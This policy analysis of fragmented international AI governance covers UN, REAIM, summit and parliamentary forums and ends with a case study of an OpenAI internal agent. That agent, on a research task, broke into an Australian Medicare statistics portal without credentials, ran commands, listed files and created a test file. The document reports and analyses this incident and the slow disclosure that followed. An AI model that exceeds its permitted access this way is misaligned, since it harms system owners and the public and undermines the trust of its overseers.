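The UN's AI Dialogue is barred from discussing military AI, and the General Assembly's resolution on military AI leaves out civilian uses. Binding law is divided the same way. The EU's AI Act exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and the Council of Europe's AI convention, which opened for signature in September 2024, does not cover national defence. OpenAI and Google, however, sell general-purpose models to the public and have also agreed to supply the Pentagon's classified networks.

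A government might want developers to warn armed forces when civilian tests show that a model hides its mistakes. Delegates at the Dialogue could discuss warnings to civilian regulators, but not to military customers. The REAIM principles cover how armed forces use AI, so they would be poorly suited to setting duties for the company that trained the model. The Geneva weapons talks would cover the model only if it chose targets. The Security Council could consider the whole proposal, but any permanent member could veto a resolution.

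Max (2025), in *High vs. Low AGI*, argues that this division is built into the politics of AI and that better diplomacy will not remove it. Engineers, regulators and customers who deal with commercial AI meet often and solve concrete problems together, so overlapping institutions can make progress. Security officials have little direct contact with a rival's programmes, must guess at its intentions, and lack both shared norms and a way to check compliance. Max therefore expects cooperation on commercial AI to continue for a long time alongside unrestrained military competition, and expects attempts at a single global regime to fail.

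Max's argument explains why the Dialogue attracted 163 delegations while the REAIM summits were losing endorsements, but it has two weaknesses. First, he describes state systems as leaning towards closed, predictable designs, whereas the Pentagon is buying the same unpredictable models that everyone else uses. Second, he accepts that armed forces borrow civilian advances, but they now borrow so much that his two categories are hard to tell apart.

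His main comparison is also weak. Max relies on a 2020 analysis of relations between the EU and Russia, in which trade and energy cooperation survived years of hostility over Ukraine, and he calls this a stable equilibrium. That cooperation lasted through eight years of tension but mostly collapsed after Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022. Russia's share of the EU's gas imports fell from about 45% in 2021 to 19% in 2024. This is a worrying precedent for anyone counting on civilian AI cooperation during a crisis over Taiwan.

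### Membership

In September 2024 an expert advisory body appointed by the UN secretary-general counted how many countries took part in seven prominent AI initiatives outside the UN. It chose initiatives that spanned several regions: the OECD's and G20's AI principles, ministerial statements by the G7 and the Global Partnership on AI, the drafting of the Council of Europe convention, and the Bletchley and Seoul texts. Seven countries took part in all of them and 118 in none. The 118 included 48 of the UN's 54 African members.

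The choice of initiatives slightly exaggerates the exclusion, because the G7 and G20 have restricted membership and the count leaves out regional work such as the African Union's AI strategy of July 2024. But the advisory body was right about the main point, since countries outside all seven initiatives had no part in writing the texts that later negotiators used as models.

The Global Dialogue has admitted countries left out of the seven initiatives. Only 75 UN members took part in any of those initiatives, so if all 163 delegations in Geneva came from UN members, at least 88 of them represented excluded countries. Aneja and Gupta add that more than half of the written suggestions came from Asia and Africa. But the excluded countries have gained no seats in the initiatives, and the Dialogue has so far made no decisions.

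Aneja and Gupta think the small American role in Geneva matters beyond the country's own vote, because American policy often shapes the positions of smaller or closely aligned countries. The United States also has more influence over frontier developers than any other government, but it is less involved in Geneva, the most inclusive forum, than in the others.

Aneja and Gupta want permanent regional meetings with the money and authority to influence the Dialogue's agenda. These would save small ministries the cost of sending people to Geneva or New York. But REAIM's African consultations led to few endorsements, which suggests keeping expectations modest, because consulting a government earlier does not necessarily make it want to sign.

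Membership also does not guarantee that a government will learn what it needs to know. Australia took part in all of the advisory body's seven initiatives except the G7's, but it still learned of the Medicare breach from an email to a public inbox.

### Pace

The UN's scientific panel cited a study in which the length of some software tasks AI agents can complete doubled every four to seven months. The table applies that rate to the time between meetings.

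| Forum | Interval | Growth in task length over the interval |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon steering committee | 3 months, the longest the law allows | 1.3 to 1.7 times |
| UN Dialogue | 10 months, July 2026 to May 2027 | 2.7 to 5.7 times |
| Civilian AI summits | 12 months, February 2025 to February 2026 | 3.3 to 8 times |
| REAIM summits | 17 months, September 2024 to February 2026 | 5.4 to 19 times |
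| Autonomous weapons talks | 24 months to the end of the new mandate | 11 to 64 times |

These figures cover only certain software tasks, and an agent that can work for twice as long is not necessarily twice as dangerous. The trend could also slow down, and the weapons experts will meet several times before 2028, although they cannot turn their text into a treaty by themselves.

A slow forum does less harm when its subject changes slowly. The rule that people must control decisions to use nuclear weapons applies as clearly to a model released in 2028 as to one released in 2023, but a list of dangerous abilities or a limit on training computation can go out of date between meetings. The EU has dealt with this by letting the Commission amend the AI Act's computing threshold without passing a new law. Forums between states have not given anyone a similar power. Yoshua Bengio's team uses a simpler,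 partial solution for evidence, publishing short updates between the annual editions of the International AI Safety Report.

More frequent meetings would not have helped with the Medicare breach. OpenAI's agent got in two days after the UN's first meeting on military AI ended in Geneva and 17 days before the Dialogue opened there. OpenAI had still not discovered the breach when the Dialogue began.

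### Follow-through

Nobody is officially responsible for checking most of the promises made at these forums. The governments that endorsed the Bletchley declaration or the REAIM texts did not appoint anyone to report on what they did next. At Seoul, companies promised to publish safety frameworks, which outsiders could check, but the count came from a private organisation, METR. In March 2025, a month after the deadline, METR found published frameworks from 12 of the 20 companies that had made the promise by then. An outsider would need access to a company's internal decisions to know whether it followed its framework.

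The OECD runs the closest thing to an official check. Since February 2025 it has invited companies to answer a questionnaire on how they apply a code of conduct that the G7 agreed in 2023, and it publishes the answers. About 20 organisations took part in the first round. Readers can use the answers to compare companies, but participation is voluntary and the OECD does not verify the answers.

REAIM's expert commission had asked for a permanent dialogue and a network of specialists, either of which could have tracked promises. RSIS thinks governments left them out because new institutions need money and staff. That is plausible, particularly for small countries. A government that does not want anyone examining its weapons programme has another reason to leave them out, and can use the cost as an excuse.

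National parliaments do better. On 18 November 2026 the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published *Guardrails for growth*, which covers ten gaps in British AI policy. According to the report, Britain lacks, among other things, legal powers to get access to models, independent checks on companies' safety claims, compulsory incident reporting and a power to stop a dangerous system. Ministers are due to reply in writing by about mid-January 2027.

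An international forum could easily copy that by listing what each government or company promised and asking for a written account before the next meeting. Aneja and Gupta suggest that the Dialogue go further by separating questions that still need debate from harms researchers have already documented, and by setting clear expectations for dealing with those harms, including compulsory disclosure.

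### The Medicare breach

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), published by the Australian Computer Society, goes through almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that an Australian minister tabled in parliament in November. The documents allow an unusually exact account of one incident. OpenAI had asked an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models, to research medical spending. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from a national health institute, then turned to a portal for Medicare statistics.

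The agent found a way to make the server carry out instructions without an account or password. It read parts of the program's files and settings, obtained a list of files and created a small test file. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent reached patient records, personal information or credentials.

| Date in Australia, 2026 | Event | Days since access |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
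| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public address at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | Agency staff read the email in a daily check | 84 |
| 19 September | The news has reached the prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute | 92 |
| 24 September | The government has made the breach public and opened a review | 97 |

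The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) gives the date of access as 18 June, which was still the date in California.

OpenAI was responsible for most of the delay. It took up to 54 days to notice the breach and at least 29 more to send an email about it. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry on 6 October that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first. He agreed that the breach might never have come to light without the company's email. In KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*, he says staff chose the email address because they saw a technical problem and looked for technical contacts.

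*Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, a summary by the news aggregator Head Topics, reports that Altman met Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, in early September, about a week before the formal notice. OpenAI's security team had known for weeks by then, but it is unclear whether Altman did. Such a meeting is a poor substitute for a procedure specifying whom employees should call.

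### Who could have acted

| Forum or body | Receive a report | Investigate | Respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Dialogue and Scientific Panel | No procedure | No | Discuss it at the next meeting or cite it in a report |
| Civilian AI summits | Nobody to receive one between summits | No | The next host could put it on the programme |
| REAIM and the autonomous weapons talks | No; the agent was neither military nor a weapon | No | No |
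| UN Security Council | Yes, from any UN member | Yes, if the situation might cause friction between states | Yes, subject to a veto |
| US-China incident channel | Not yet working, and Australia is not a party | No | No |
| Australian government and parliament | Yes | In part; they can question OpenAI | Yes, under Australian law |

The Security Council had the widest mandate, but few ambassadors would regard the theft of Medicare statistics as a threat to international peace. The UN's directory of national contacts for serious cyber incidents would have suited the case better. It has operated since May 2024, and more than 100 countries have joined. If OpenAI had told the American government, an American official could have used the directory to warn an Australian one.

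Existing reporting laws probably did not require that. Since January 2026, California has required frontier developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, but it defines these mostly in terms of deaths, injuries and catastrophic risk. The EU's AI Act also requires reports of serious incidents involving the most capable models, and it too defines seriousness mainly by the harm done. The Medicare agent did little harm, but it showed that a model could break into a government system during an ordinary research task. A planner would want to know that before a more capable model broke into a hospital's systems.

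Nobody outside OpenAI appears to have fully investigated why the agent behaved as it did. Head Topics reports that the Australian Federal Police had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime.

The government's review looked mostly at the government's own arrangements. Under the *Terms of Reference* from the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, it was to examine whether laws, reporting duties and information-sharing were adequate. Services Australia, whose staff had taken a day and a half to open the email, was among the agencies that helped.

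On 10 November the government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations. CNA's *Australia tightens AI oversight rules after OpenAI agent breached government website* reported that AI companies would have to disclose misbehaving models immediately. The recommendation itself is weaker, asking the government to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). Accepting that wording does not oblige the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, to legislate, though he may well do so, since he has spoken as if the decision were final. The government published the recommendations without the review's findings, so outsiders cannot judge whether the findings support them.

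### Remedies and their costs

Incident notification would have helped most in this case. After the Chernobyl disaster in April 1986, governments took five months to adopt a convention requiring countries to warn their neighbours of nuclear accidents that could affect them. A similar convention for AI would first need national reporting laws, as the US-China channel does. The Australian review was supposed to inform work on common global standards for such reports. The OECD published a common reporting format in February 2025, which negotiators could use as a starting point.

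Requiring incident reports by law would burden both companies and governments. According to Information Age, OpenAI said it was spending more than $500,000 a day to search about 50 petabytes of records for similar incidents, using some 7,000 specialised processors. A small developer could not afford such a search, so a law might have to require less of small developers. OpenAI has also notified more than 100 organisations worldwide, so a government that required reports of every minor case would need staff to sort them. The reports would also be sensitive, because a description of an unrepaired flaw is useful to attackers.

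Faster notice is possible. KBC reports that OpenAI told the government of New South Wales about a later breach within 48 hours, after it had begun monitoring training runs in real time. The company did this voluntarily, while under public pressure, and Kwon said it would support compulsory rules. Head Topics reports that Australia expects to give companies that report promptly some protection from penalties. That should encourage honesty, but also reduce the penalties for some careless developers.

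The Federation of American Scientists proposed a coordination centre that would combine intelligence, operational planning and policy analysis on advanced AI. Such a centre would address delays inside a government. In Australia, it might have shortened the nine days that the news took to get from an agency's inbox to the prime minister's office, but it would not have shortened the 83 days before the news reached that inbox.

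The National Counterterrorism Center, the partial model for that proposal, did not always get agencies to combine what they knew. In December 2009, five years after it was created, intelligence agencies failed to put together their information about a man who tried to blow up an airliner over Detroit. A new AI centre would also have to recruit from the small group of experts that AI safety institutes, armed forces and regulators already compete for, so it could easily weaken the offices it was meant to connect.

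A joint civilian-military track would deal with the gap in scope, and its drawbacks are mostly political. If governments reopened the Dialogue's terms, the United States could renew its objections to global governance, and other countries might refuse to discuss their weapons. Based on Max's argument, another danger is that officials tend to classify information and restrict contact once they treat commercial AI as a security matter, which makes practical cooperation harder.

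A less ambitious version would need no new mandate. A REAIM host could invite developers of general-purpose models to explain what civilian tests have found, or individual members of the scientific panel could brief defence officials in a personal capacity. These meetings would produce no rules, but they would at least give military buyers of a model the same information as its domestic regulators.

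### The case for separate forums

Some scholars think overlapping forums are safer than a single one. Robert Keohane and David Victor argued in 2011 that a loose set of climate institutions could be more flexible and adaptable than one comprehensive treaty. In 2020 Peter Cihon, Matthijs Maas and Luke Kemp weighed the same choice for AI. They thought a central body could save effort and make it harder for governments to choose whichever forum suited them best. But they also thought it would be slow to set up and hard to change, and that a badly designed one could be worse than fragmentation.

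Later events give them some support. Human control of nuclear weapons dropped out of the REAIM text in February 2026, but it remained in a General Assembly resolution and in Biden and Xi's Lima statement. The American government voted against the UN's resolution on military AI, but the meeting that the resolution called for still took place. In a single forum that worked by consensus, the same objection would have stopped everything. Keeping military AI out of the Dialogue probably also made it easier for many governments to attend.

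Separate forums back each other up only where they overlap. Several of them cover nuclear weapons, so the failure of one mattered less. The Medicare breach fell outside nearly all of them, and adding another forum with the same kind of mandate would not have helped. Separate forums are also harder for a small foreign ministry to follow, since the same few diplomats have to cover all of them.

Although this is a good argument against merging the forums, it is a weak argument against connecting them. The 1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident connected civilian and military concerns without a merger. It requires governments to report accidents at civilian and military reactors, and lets them choose whether to report accidents with nuclear weapons. The United States, the Soviet Union, China, Britain and France declared that they would report those too, and they kept their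 arms control talks separate.
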